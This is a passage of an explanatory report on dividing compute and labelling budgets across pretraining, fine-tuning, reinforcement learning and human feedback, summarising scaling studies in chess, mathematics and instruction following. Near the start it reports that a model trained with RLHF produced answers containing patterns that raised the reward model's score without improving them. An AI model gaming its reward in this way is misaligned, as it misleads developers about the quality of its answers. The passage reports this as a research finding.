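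*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance study, reports the same rise and fall in instruction following. Adding five million prompts to the original one million brought no improvement. Overall scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. The reward model rated about 90% of the model's answers to the new prompts above reference answers that were supposed to be the best available. The researchers read the highly rated answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer.

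They kept only the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest rewards, where the model had more to learn and fewer ways to exploit the reward, and began training with code and mathematics. This raised the score on their own test set by 1.1 points compared with training on the original prompts. So extra RLHF compute is worthwhile only while the reward model remains a good guide. After that, it is better to improve the reward.

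### A ceiling on reinforcement learning

A program that checks mathematical answers is much harder to fool than a reward model, so scores can level off without falling. Khatri and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, and A is the ceiling on that share. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 25% with a ceiling of 61%, and B is 2. It reaches 43% at C_mid. Doubling the compute from there adds 11 points, the next doubling adds 5, and the one after that adds less than 2.

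The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 on a single run. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half. Some changes in method raised the model's performance ceiling, while others only helped it reach the ceiling faster. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first, so a developer who compares two methods in short runs can choose the wrong one.

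More recent work suggests that the ceiling isn't always predictable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted the results with both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which means that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps, the two fitted almost equally well. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line and kept improving, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. A good fit early in training therefore did not show whether a ceiling was near.

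Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. After training only on the same mathematics problems, Qwen3's and Google's Gemma 3's scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics, so the effect on other abilities depended on the base model. Instruction following may therefore not improve along the same curve as mathematics.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues studied small networks that play two video games. In both games, an agent trained with ten times the compute should outscore the original about 80% of the time. But in one game, the larger of two networks was ahead at a low budget, behind at three times that budget, and ahead again at ten times. This was probably because the agents were dropping one skill to learn a more rewarding one that didn't require a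 larger network. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law can hold for every reinforcement learning task. Their agents weren't language models, so these results are only a reason for caution.

### Too much pretraining

A developer can also increase pretraining compute by training on more text instead of using a larger model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this with OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Its developers had released versions saved at different points in pretraining. The researchers gave each version the same kind of instruction tuning, adjusting the learning rate for each.

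The base model kept improving with more pretraining text. After instruction tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion, so half of its pretraining compute brought no benefit after tuning. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, although the losses were small.

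Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. To test it, they pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise to the parameters and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern.

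If L(D) is the base model's loss after D tokens of pretraining and Δ(D) is the damage from later changes, the loss after tuning is

L(D) + Δ(D)

Pretraining on more text lowers the base model's loss but increases the damage from tuning. Suppose doubling the text lowers the base model's loss by 0.03 and adds 0.01 to the damage. The tuned model still improves. If the next doubling lowers the loss by 0.02 and adds 0.03 to the damage, the tuned model gets worse even though its base model got better.

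Larger parameter changes make this turning point come sooner. A developer can delay it with a lower learning rate, but the model then learns less from the tuning data.

The OLMo-1B versions all came from one pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the learning rate, as well as the amount of text, may have contributed to the result. The experiments with small models avoided this problem by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and the effect still appeared. However, the researchers did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

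### When longer pretraining still pays

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about long pretraining. They compared small models trained on a lot of text with larger models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, using the same pretraining compute for both. After fine-tuning, the small models still did better on all three tests. On SciQ, a set of science questions, an 84-million-parameter model solved 66.8%, compared with 57.6% for a 347-million-parameter model. The best amount of text per parameter was somewhat lower than before fine-tuning, which fits the idea that models trained on more text per parameter are harder to tune, but it was still far above 20 tokens.

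The two studies asked different questions:

| | Springer and colleagues | Roberts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Amount of text, for a model of fixed size | Model size and amount of text, for fixed pretraining compute |
| Fine-tuning data | General instructions or images, and single tasks for the smallest models | Examples of the task in the test |
| What they tested | The tuned task and other abilities | The tuned task |
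| Answers per question | One | More for smaller models, for equal compute |

The last row makes a large difference. Roberts and colleagues counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, and smaller models got more attempts because each one takes less compute. On SciQ, the 84-million-parameter model had about 12 attempts per question and the larger model had about 3. If all questions were equally hard, the smaller model would succeed on about 9% of single attempts and the larger on about 26%. The larger model would then be the better choice for a user who reads only one answer and can't check it. The benefit of long pretraining is clearer when a program can pick out the right answer, which is rarely possible for open-ended requests.

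The kind of post-training may matter as well. Reinforcement learning, which Springer and colleagues left for future work, may do less damage than supervised fine-tuning because it builds on the model's own responses. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 on demonstrations of mathematics, its scores fell on every kind of task outside mathematics, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics raised some scores and lowered others. But the demonstrations came from a Qwen model, whose style suited Gemma less well, and supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times higher than reinforcement learning did. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* examines the link between pretraining and reinforcement learning more directly, in chess and mathematics.

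Developers already pretrain small models for a long time. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. That is more than the ratio at which the 7-billion-parameter OLMo had not yet got worse, but less than the ratio at which OLMo-1B had. The aligned Llama 3 8B did better on MT-Bench than the aligned Llama 2 70B, which had far less pretraining text per parameter, so a heavily pretrained model can still become a good chatbot. But Meta had also improved its alignment training in the meantime, so the comparison can't show whether Llama 3 8B would have been better with less pretraining text.

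## What is the best split of a fixed compute budget?

Suppose a developer can spend C FLOP on one model. The developer has to choose the number of parameters N, the number of pretraining tokens T, and the compute left for post-training, C_post. Pretraining takes 6NT, so the problem is to

maximise R(N, T, C_post), subject to 6NT + C_post = C

where R is a score such as the share of problems solved. More pretraining gives post-training a better starting point but leaves less compute for it.

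At the best split, a little more compute must add the same amount to the score in either stage, because otherwise the developer could gain by moving some compute to the other stage. Take a model of fixed size whose score is currently rising at a rate of a points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute and b points per tenfold increase in post-training compute. A small extra amount of compute then raises the score in proportion to a / C_pre in pretraining and b / C_post in post-training. Setting these equal gives the best share for post-training:

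C_post / C = b / (a + b)

If a is 15 and b is 5, post-training should get a quarter of the compute. To use this rule, a developer has to know both rates for the same model and score, but very few experiments have measured both.

### Training chess models from start to finish

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured both rates in chess, where very small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. The models read and write only chess moves. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for events such as check.

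Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 33,000 chess puzzles. Each example listed several ways the game might continue and then gave the solution, so the model learned to try out lines of play before choosing a move. Reinforcement learning used 62,300 puzzles, with eight attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. Pretraining takes 6N operations per token, while reinforcement learning takes 10N: 2N to generate the token, 2N to run the reference model for the drift penalty, and 6N to update the parameters.

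The researchers ran reinforcement learning on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining text, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. For each total budget, they looked for the combination that solved the most puzzles in a single attempt (pass@1). With the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, starting reinforcement learning earlier did not make up for a weakly pretrained model.

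### A joint law for the two stages

To predict the result of splits they had not tried, the researchers fitted a formula with three parts. The first is an ordinary pretraining law for the loss:

L(N, T) = 0.412 + A / N^0.40 + B / T^0.68

For language, Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents were about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for text. Doubling the text therefore reduces the last term by 38% in chess and 18% in language. This is one reason to expect the best split to be different for language models.

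The second part describes how the score rises during reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve levels off eventually, but most of the chess runs were too short to show this. The researchers therefore used a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The third part predicts that line from the pretraining:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85 L)

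Here f(L) is the predicted score after 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute. A lower pretraining loss raises f, and each tenfold increase in pretraining tokens adds about 1.7 points to g. Larger models also have a slightly higher g. The loss predicts f with a rank correlation of 0.99, and the correlation between g and the number of pretraining tokens is 0.84.

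The published constants don't include A, B or the starting level of g, so a worked example has to assume some values. Suppose the total budget is 10²⁰ FLOP and a model reaches a loss of 0.45, of which 0.02 would disappear with unlimited text. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 5 points. Differentiating f gives the current rate of gain from more text:

2.303 × 12.85 × 0.400 × 0.679 × 0.02 ≈ 0.16

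That is 16 points per tenfold increase. About 1 point comes off because a steeper reinforcement learning curve is worth less in a run shorter than 10²⁰ FLOP. With a = 15 and b = 5, the best share for reinforcement learning is 25%. Putting other splits into the same formula shows what a wrong choice would cost:

| Share for reinforcement learning | Predicted share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 39.2% |
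| 25% | 40.1% |
| 50% | 38.6% |
| 75% | 32.7% |

Any share between 10% and 50% comes within two points of the best result. Predicted scores were also nearly flat around the best split. A developer therefore doesn't need to find the exact share, but should avoid extremes.

### From 20% to 28%

The researchers used the formula to search about 400 splits at each of 260 budgets, for 13 model sizes. The best model size increased with the budget. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% when the 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice to about 28% for the 680-million-parameter model. The amount of pretraining text stayed close to the amount that would minimise the loss for the same pretraining compute, so planning for reinforcement learning didn't require an unusually long or short pretraining run.

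Reinforcement learning's share rises because extra pretraining text helps less and less, while the reinforcement learning curve gets steeper. Taken to its limit, the formula would give almost the whole budget to reinforcement learning, because it uses a straight line with no ceiling. Only the 20-million-parameter runs lasted long enough to estimate a ceiling, which ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved and was higher for models with a lower pretraining loss.

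The percentages are less certain than the upward trend. When the researchers left out all runs of one size and predicted them from the others, the typical error in g was 0.6 to 1.1 points. A 1-point error in the worked example would move the best share to 21% or 29%, a range about as wide as the whole reported rise. Still, the range of nearly optimal splits moved up as compute grew, so the trend seems sound.

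The chess models of every size also used the same learning rate in reinforcement learning, which may have suited some sizes better than others. In their video-game experiments, Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by finding the best settings for each budget before comparing model sizes.

A share of FLOP can also differ a lot from a share of computing time. In the chess experiment, 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, the training would have used only about 1% of the arithmetic such chips can do in that time. Pretraining usually keeps chips much busier, so reinforcement learning that uses a quarter of the FLOP could account for well over a quarter of the chip rental cost.

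### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The best split also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles the chess models solved in one attempt (pass@1). But it clearly raised the share solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) only for the 20-million-parameter model. For the larger models, pass@16 hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining was often a better use of compute for improving pass@16.

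A model's pass@1 can improve while its pass@16 gets worse. Suppose it solves one problem on 50% of attempts and a harder one on 5%. Its average pass@1 is 27.5% and its average pass@16 is 78%. If training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to 1%, average pass@1 rises to 48%, but average pass@16 falls to 57% because the model now rarely solves the harder problem even in 16 attempts.

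Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only strengthens its existing tendencies. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes three positions. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens the base model's tendencies, since base models match or beat the trained ones when both get many attempts. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that it combines existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) report sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. If reinforcement learning only strengthens existing tendencies, a developer who wants new abilities should put more compute into pretraining.

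Chess allows a direct test because the researchers could estimate the probability of every legal move before and after training. Pure sharpening would raise all the probabilities to the same power and rescale them to sum to 100%. With a power of 2, three moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. The best-fitting power for a 50-million-parameter model after 750 training steps was 1.35, so there was some sharpening, but it explained only 17% of the overall change in the model's choices.

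On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three, and sometimes raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already ranked first. In one very hard position, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. The right move rose to first place during reinforcement learning, but another wrong move also kept a substantial probability.

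These results fit neither extreme view. If a model already makes a move 3% of the time, making that move more common hardly counts as a new ability, but a user who sees only one answer would almost never have got it before training. Whether training finds such moves seems to depend on the pretrained model and the training problems. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reinforcement learning brings real gains, measured with 128 attempts, only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are difficult but not out of reach.

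The dispute matters less for most chatbot users, who read only one answer, than it does in mathematics and code, where a program can pick a correct answer from many.

### The same pattern in mathematics

To test whether the chess results extend to language, the same researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They saved 14 versions between 10 and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on about 859,000 worked solutions, and then ran reinforcement learning on 24,900 problems. The pattern was similar. Versions with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and those trained on more text also improved faster.

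Unlike the chess sweep, this experiment doesn't give a best split. It tested only one model size, and reinforcement learning on the longest-pretrained version used at most about 8% as much compute as its pretraining. Shares of 20% and 28% therefore remain untested in language at that scale.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* covers a much wider range of sizes, with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on mathematics. Larger models learned more from the same compute, as in chess, but this advantage levelled off as size increased. The study takes the pretrained models as given, so it does not test whether the larger ones were worth their additional pretraining.

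### A model simple enough to solve

In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) took a more theoretical approach. They replaced the language model with networks simple enough to describe with equations, so that they could optimise pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning together.

In their model, pretraining finds the directions in the data that carry useful information. A single-layer network then makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, six in the allocation experiments. SFT corrects each decision separately, but a fixed share of the labels is wrong. Reinforcement learning gives a reward only when all six decisions are right. A network that guesses at random succeeds once in 64 attempts, so it learns very slowly at first. At 90% accuracy per decision, it succeeds on 53% of attempts. Training with SFT first gets the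 network past this slow start. The researchers saw the same effect when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics. With reinforcement learning alone, its reward stayed near zero at first, while versions trained with SFT first improved sooner.

Pretraining took the largest share of the optimal budget. It limits how low the later stages can bring the error, and halving that limit takes about four times as much pretraining data. When the researchers allowed only one stage after pretraining, SFT beat reinforcement learning at small budgets and lost to it at large ones. Using all three stages was best wherever compute was scarce.

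Noisier labels shifted the best split from SFT toward reinforcement learning. In one version of the model, with a fixed learning rate and 20% of labels wrong, SFT levels off at an error rate of about 30% even with unlimited pretraining data. But the model assumes that rewards are always right. That assumption fits a program that checks arithmetic, but not a reward model trained on human preferences, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time. So the result doesn't mean that a developer with unreliable raters should choose RLHF over demonstrations.

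The analytical model and the chess experiment also give different results for large budgets. In chess, the best share for reinforcement learning kept rising, while in Patel and colleagues' model it rose and then fell. One likely reason is that the chess researchers used the same SFT recipe throughout, whereas Patel and colleagues could lengthen SFT as the budget grew, which improved the final result after reinforcement learning. A developer who keeps SFT fixed may therefore give reinforcement learning some compute that would be more useful for SFT.

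Theories of SFT differ, though. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* concludes that SFT works best with a few well-chosen, difficult examples, and that too many can weaken what the model learned in pretraining. It also concludes that reinforcement learning keeps improving with more data if the tasks aren't too hard. If this is right, reinforcement learning should get a larger share of the budget as it grows, as in the chess results.

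### EvoLM and the stage in between

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models from scratch through every stage. Most had 1 or 4 billion parameters. Unlike the chess experiment, theirs included a stage of continued pretraining on mathematical text. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems for three of their models. The first two used about the same pretraining compute, and the third used twice as much.

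| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% |

The second model has 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for the lowest loss, but it did worse than the smaller model trained on more text. Doubling its pretraining text added 12 points to its final score, while reinforcement learning added 4 to 6 points to each model. Cutting that model's pretraining short to free compute for reinforcement learning would therefore probably have been a mistake. But the benefit of more general text levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter in these experiments.

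The kind of text made an even larger difference. A 1-billion-parameter model that went straight from general pretraining to SFT solved 6% of a set of school mathematics problems. Adding 50 billion tokens of mathematical text between the two stages raised this to 19%, and replacing 8 billion of those tokens with general text raised it to 21%. Without the mathematical text, reinforcement learning sometimes made results worse than SFT alone. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* also found that, for the same compute, including a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning gave better results than reinforcement learning alone. The best split of a compute budget may therefore include a middle stage as well as pretraining and alignment training.

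Qi and colleagues also divided 100,000 post-training examples between SFT and reinforcement learning. The best split depended on whether the model was tested on mathematics, the subject of the training, or on other subjects, such as logic and code. Accuracy on mathematics rose as SFT's share grew to about 70,000 examples. On the other subjects, the best result came from giving 90,000 examples to reinforcement learning.

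Longer reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent, but after about four passes over the data it lowered pass@16, as the sharpening view predicts. With 350,000 or more examples, performance dropped sharply because the models' answers exceeded the length limit.

Taking snapshots from one long pretraining run uses less compute than training a separate model for each budget, but comparing those snapshots would make short pretraining look worse than it is. In one comparison, a snapshot at 40 billion tokens solved 9% of the easiest competition problems within 16 attempts, while a model that had completed a run of that length solved 18%. Part of the reason is that the snapshot hadn't gone through the final lowering of the learning rate. The 1-billion-parameter mathematics experiment dealt with this by finishing each of its 14 versions with 5 billion tokens at a falling learning rate.

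### Splitting pretraining itself

A developer also has to decide how much of pretraining should be general. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, studied this at Apple. They sorted web text into 16 subject areas, pretrained one model on everything, made 16 copies, and trained each copy on one area. A question then goes to the copy whose area fits it best. If the shared model sees D tokens and each copy sees D′ more, the budget is

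D + 16D′ = D_total

A token of shared training helps all 16 copies, while a token of specialised training helps only one, but helps it more. The best split depends on how much the areas have in common. In a small test, the researchers trained models to memorise two phone books. When the phone books were identical, more shared training was always better. When they shared half their entries or none, and the training budget was tight, accuracy was highest with 20% to 40% shared training.

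For language models, the best amount of general text grew with the budget, but its share of the budget fell. A 1.3-billion-parameter model with a budget of 720 billion tokens did best with 340 billion of them on general text, leaving about 24 billion for each specialised copy. The copies averaged 1.5 to 2 points more on question-answering tests than a single model trained only on general text with the same total budget. Like the chess study, this suggests that specialised training should get a larger share as budgets grow. But the specialised stage was next-token prediction on ordinary text, and Seto and colleagues measured only loss and answers to standard questions.

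### Where the compute goes within reinforcement learning

A fixed compute budget for reinforcement learning can be divided among generating answers, scoring them, and updating the model. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) compared different splits on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best observed share for updates was about 72% when a simple rule checked the answers, and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the steps of each solution.

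The compute used by the reward model seems to explain nearly all of that difference. Per token, a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 billion operations to generate an answer and 18 billion to learn from it, so updates take 75% of the compute. A 7-billion-parameter reward model adds 14 billion operations, which lowers that share to 47%. This is a rough count, because Wilhelm and Kao updated only a small set of added parameters. The best recipe had hardly changed, but part of the budget now went to scoring. The same applies to RLHF, where scoring answers with a large reward model can take more compute than generating them.

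The best split also depended on the measure. Accuracy on new problems was usually highest with the most updates, but an AI judge rated the reasoning highest at a middle setting. These differences were small. The best accuracies under the different kinds of reward ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, a sample size that gives a margin of error of about 4 points. Wilhelm and Kao don't propose a universal best share, and their data wouldn't support one.

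Developers also have to choose between using more prompts and sampling more answers to each prompt. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a rule for this from a bound on the error in estimated rewards. If every answer takes the same compute, the bound is lowest with one answer per prompt and as many prompts as possible. If reading the prompt takes a lot of compute compared with writing an answer, more answers per prompt become worthwhile, and the best number grows as the 2/3 power of the ratio between the two. An eightfold higher ratio would justify four times as many answers. Many developers can't sample only one answer per prompt, because they use the same algorithm as the chess experiment, which scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt.

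### No comparable test of instruction following

These experiments measure next-token loss or performance on chess moves, mathematics or standard questions. None uses open-ended requests or human judges, and Qi and colleagues list instruction following among the areas they did not explore. A brief literature search found no study that varies both pretraining and post-training compute and measures the result with IFEval or human preferences.

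The closest study found in the search was *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), which evaluates Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters on tests including IFEval and a test of helpfulness. But it starts from existing models and varies only how training examples are divided between SFT and reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether more pretraining would have helped more than either.

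Returns can fall much faster in RLHF than in chess, so applying the 20% to 28% from chess would be a mistake. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the gains from sampling more responses work out to only about 1.2 points per tenfold increase with a small reward model and 0.2 with a large one. If tenfold more pretraining compute would have added 10 points, the rule b / (a + b) would give RLHF about 10% of the budget with the small reward model and less than 2% with the large one. The 10 points are only an assumption, and the scores came from reasoning and knowledge tests. The answer could be very different for people's preferences, since GPT-3's win rates hardly rose with size before alignment training.

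An experiment that measured both rates for instruction following wouldn't need to be very large. The chess models are far too small to hold a conversation, but pretraining the 1-billion-parameter mathematics model took about 21 petaflop/s-days, less than 1% of GPT-3's total. About 1,000 independent comparisons per model would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points when the models are evenly matched. Testing 36 combinations would therefore take about 36,000 comparisons, fewer than the 65,000 that OpenAI collected for its summarisation work in 2020.

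## How should a money budget be divided between computing and human labels?

Alignment training looked almost free in 2022 partly because OpenAI published the compute it used but not what it paid its contractors. A fair comparison with pretraining has to measure both compute and labor in dollars. Bai, Ritter and Xu did this for a much smaller problem in *Pre-train or Annotate?* (2021).

### Pretraining and labels under one budget

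The task was to find named items, such as chemicals and devices, in descriptions of laboratory procedures and identify the relations between them. Students labelled sentences for $13 an hour, or $0.44 to $1.02 per sentence. A developer could spend the whole budget on labels and fine-tune BERT, a general language model that was free to download. Or the developer could first spend $620 on 74 hours of cloud computing to pretrain a new model, ProcBERT, mostly on scientific papers and patents, then spend the rest on labels.

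The table shows one of the six text combinations they tested. The scores are F1, which here combines the share of items the model finds with the share of its results that are correct.

| Budget | All on labels | ProcBERT, then labels |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | 73.2 (1,590 sentences) | 72.4 (181 sentences) |
| $1,500 | 73.5 (3,409 sentences) | 75.2 (2,000 sentences) |
| $2,300 | 74.1 (5,227 sentences) | 75.9 (3,818 sentences) |

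At $700, spending the whole budget on labels worked better in all six combinations. At $1,500, pretraining worked better in all four combinations that had enough labelled text to compare. The break-even budget was between $775 and $1,395, depending on the kind of text and on whether labelled text from a related field already existed.

This is probably because the first labels cover the common items and later ones mostly repeat them. At one budget where the two options tied overall, ProcBERT scored higher on items the labels had not covered (57.2 against 55.8) and slightly lower on those they had (84.8 against 85.4).

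These dollar figures aren't useful to a chatbot developer today, because the models had a few hundred million parameters at most and could only mark up text. Pretraining a competitive chatbot would take more than $620. But pretraining is still a fixed cost that a developer pays up front and can spread over many tasks. If three tasks had shared ProcBERT, each would have had to cover only about $207, and pretraining would have been worthwhile at smaller budgets.

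### Written answers or comparisons

Most developers now start from an existing base model and have to divide a label budget between written answers, used for supervised fine-tuning, and comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters more than 1,000 times, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. With fewer than about 1,000 examples, spending everything on written answers worked best. Above that, the best share for comparisons grew with the budget. On summaries, helpfulness and school mathematics, models trained on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written answers, did about as well as models trained on 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them written answers.

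Training without written answers worked badly, especially in mathematics, where the base model often gave an answer without any reasoning. Spending less than 10% of the budget on supervised finetuning (SFT) fixed most of this problem. Instruction following improved more gradually as SFT's share of the budget grew.

*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (September 2026) asks how precise the split has to be. The researchers tested five splits, from no SFT to only SFT, on mathematics, instruction following, summaries and helpfulness. Most budgets were at most 15,000 examples, and only mathematics and instruction following included a model as large as 14 billion parameters. If P(r) is the score when SFT gets a share r of the budget, a split is near-optimal when

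P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) · P_best

where ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, near-optimal splits covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks, for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The results were similar with DPO and with reinforcement learning.

The choice of split matters more than this suggests, because the 10% tolerance applies to the whole score rather than to the improvement from training. Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 on helpfulness before training and about 2.3 after it. A split that reached only 2.07 would count as near-optimal, although it would lose more than three-quarters of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that a wide near-optimal region can simply mean that no split helps much. Larger models also tended to have wider regions, partly because their scores were higher and 10% of a higher score is more points.

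The more useful result is that a small model can help choose the split for a large one. The single best split did not always carry over, but the near-optimal region usually did. The recommended procedure is to try the five splits on the smallest model in the family, using the full label budget, and take the middle of its near-optimal region. That choice was also near-optimal for the larger model in 94.3% of cases at a 5% tolerance. These tests went up to 8 billion parameters. A separate comparison shows how often a split was within 5% of the larger model's best score:

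| Task and model family | Split found on a small model | Always half and half |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 95% | 20% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 95% | 40% |
| Instruction following, Qwen2.5 | 90% | 60% |

With 10,000 examples per run, the five trials on the 1-billion-parameter model together took about as much computing as one run of the 8-billion-parameter model, which cost roughly $2. The trials add no labeling cost if the developer reuses their labels for the large model.

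These results may not fully apply to a commercial chatbot. The researchers trained each model on examples that closely matched its test, whereas a chatbot has to handle all kinds of requests. They also updated only a small set of added parameters and measured instruction following with IFEval, which doesn't test open-ended writing.

### When more computing can't replace labels

During RLHF, a developer can also spend on more prompts, more answers per prompt or more comparisons for the reward model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (February 2026) gives an upper bound on the gap between a model's measured performance and its true performance. With n prompts and K answers to each, the bound is

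(1 + 2βτ) · [ √(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK) ] + C · √L + clipping error

The first part is sampling error. β is the strength of the drift penalty, τ is a cap on the log ratio inside it, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. L is the reward model's mean squared error on responses like the ones people labelled, and C grows as the language model's responses become less like the labelled ones. The last term is the error that the cap introduces.

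Suppose a developer uses InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts with one answer each, and that β is 0.02, τ is 10 and δ is 5%. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the sampling part of the bound is about 0.024. If the reward model's typical error is 0.1 and C is 2, the reward part is 0.2. Doubling the number of prompts would lower the bound by 0.007, while new comparisons that reduced C to 1.5 would lower it by 0.05. More prompts and answers can't reduce the reward part, so a developer eventually has to buy better labels, preferably on the current model's responses.

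The proof assumes that prompts are independent, that the true reward lies between 0 and 1, and that every response the model now gives had some chance of appearing in the labelled data. It doesn't include a formula for the best number of comparisons to buy, because it doesn't specify how quickly L and C fall as that number grows. It also bounds an error in measurement but doesn't predict how much a model will improve.

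### What labels cost

Published prices for human labels are scarce and vary widely. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) put the price of a comparison at $0.67 from a human and an estimated $0.06 from an AI model, based on OpenAI's GPT-4 prices. Lambert gives $1 to more than $10 for a human comparison as of 2026, and less than $0.01 for an AI comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues paid even less when they used GPT-4o, and they cite a 2021 estimate for the price of human-written examples.

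| Label | Price each | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison by a person, 2023 | $0.67 | Lee and colleagues |
| Comparison by a person, 2026 | $1 to over $10 | Lambert |
| Example written by a person, 2021 | $0.50 to $1.00 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Comparison by GPT-4, 2023 (estimate) | $0.06 | Lee and colleagues |
| Comparison by GPT-4o, 2025 | $0.0011 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Answer by GPT-4o, 2025 | $0.0023 | Raghavendra and colleagues |

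The human-written examples that cost $0.50 to $1.00 were probably short. Careful answers to customers' requests, like the ones OpenAI's contractors wrote, would take longer and cost more.

Developers usually buy comparisons in bulk. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At $1 to $10 each, that would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. The developer often throws away much of what arrives in the first weeks, when buyer and supplier are still refining the instructions. Unlike written answers, comparisons can also go out of date if training falls behind schedule, because they should be between responses from the developer's own recent models.

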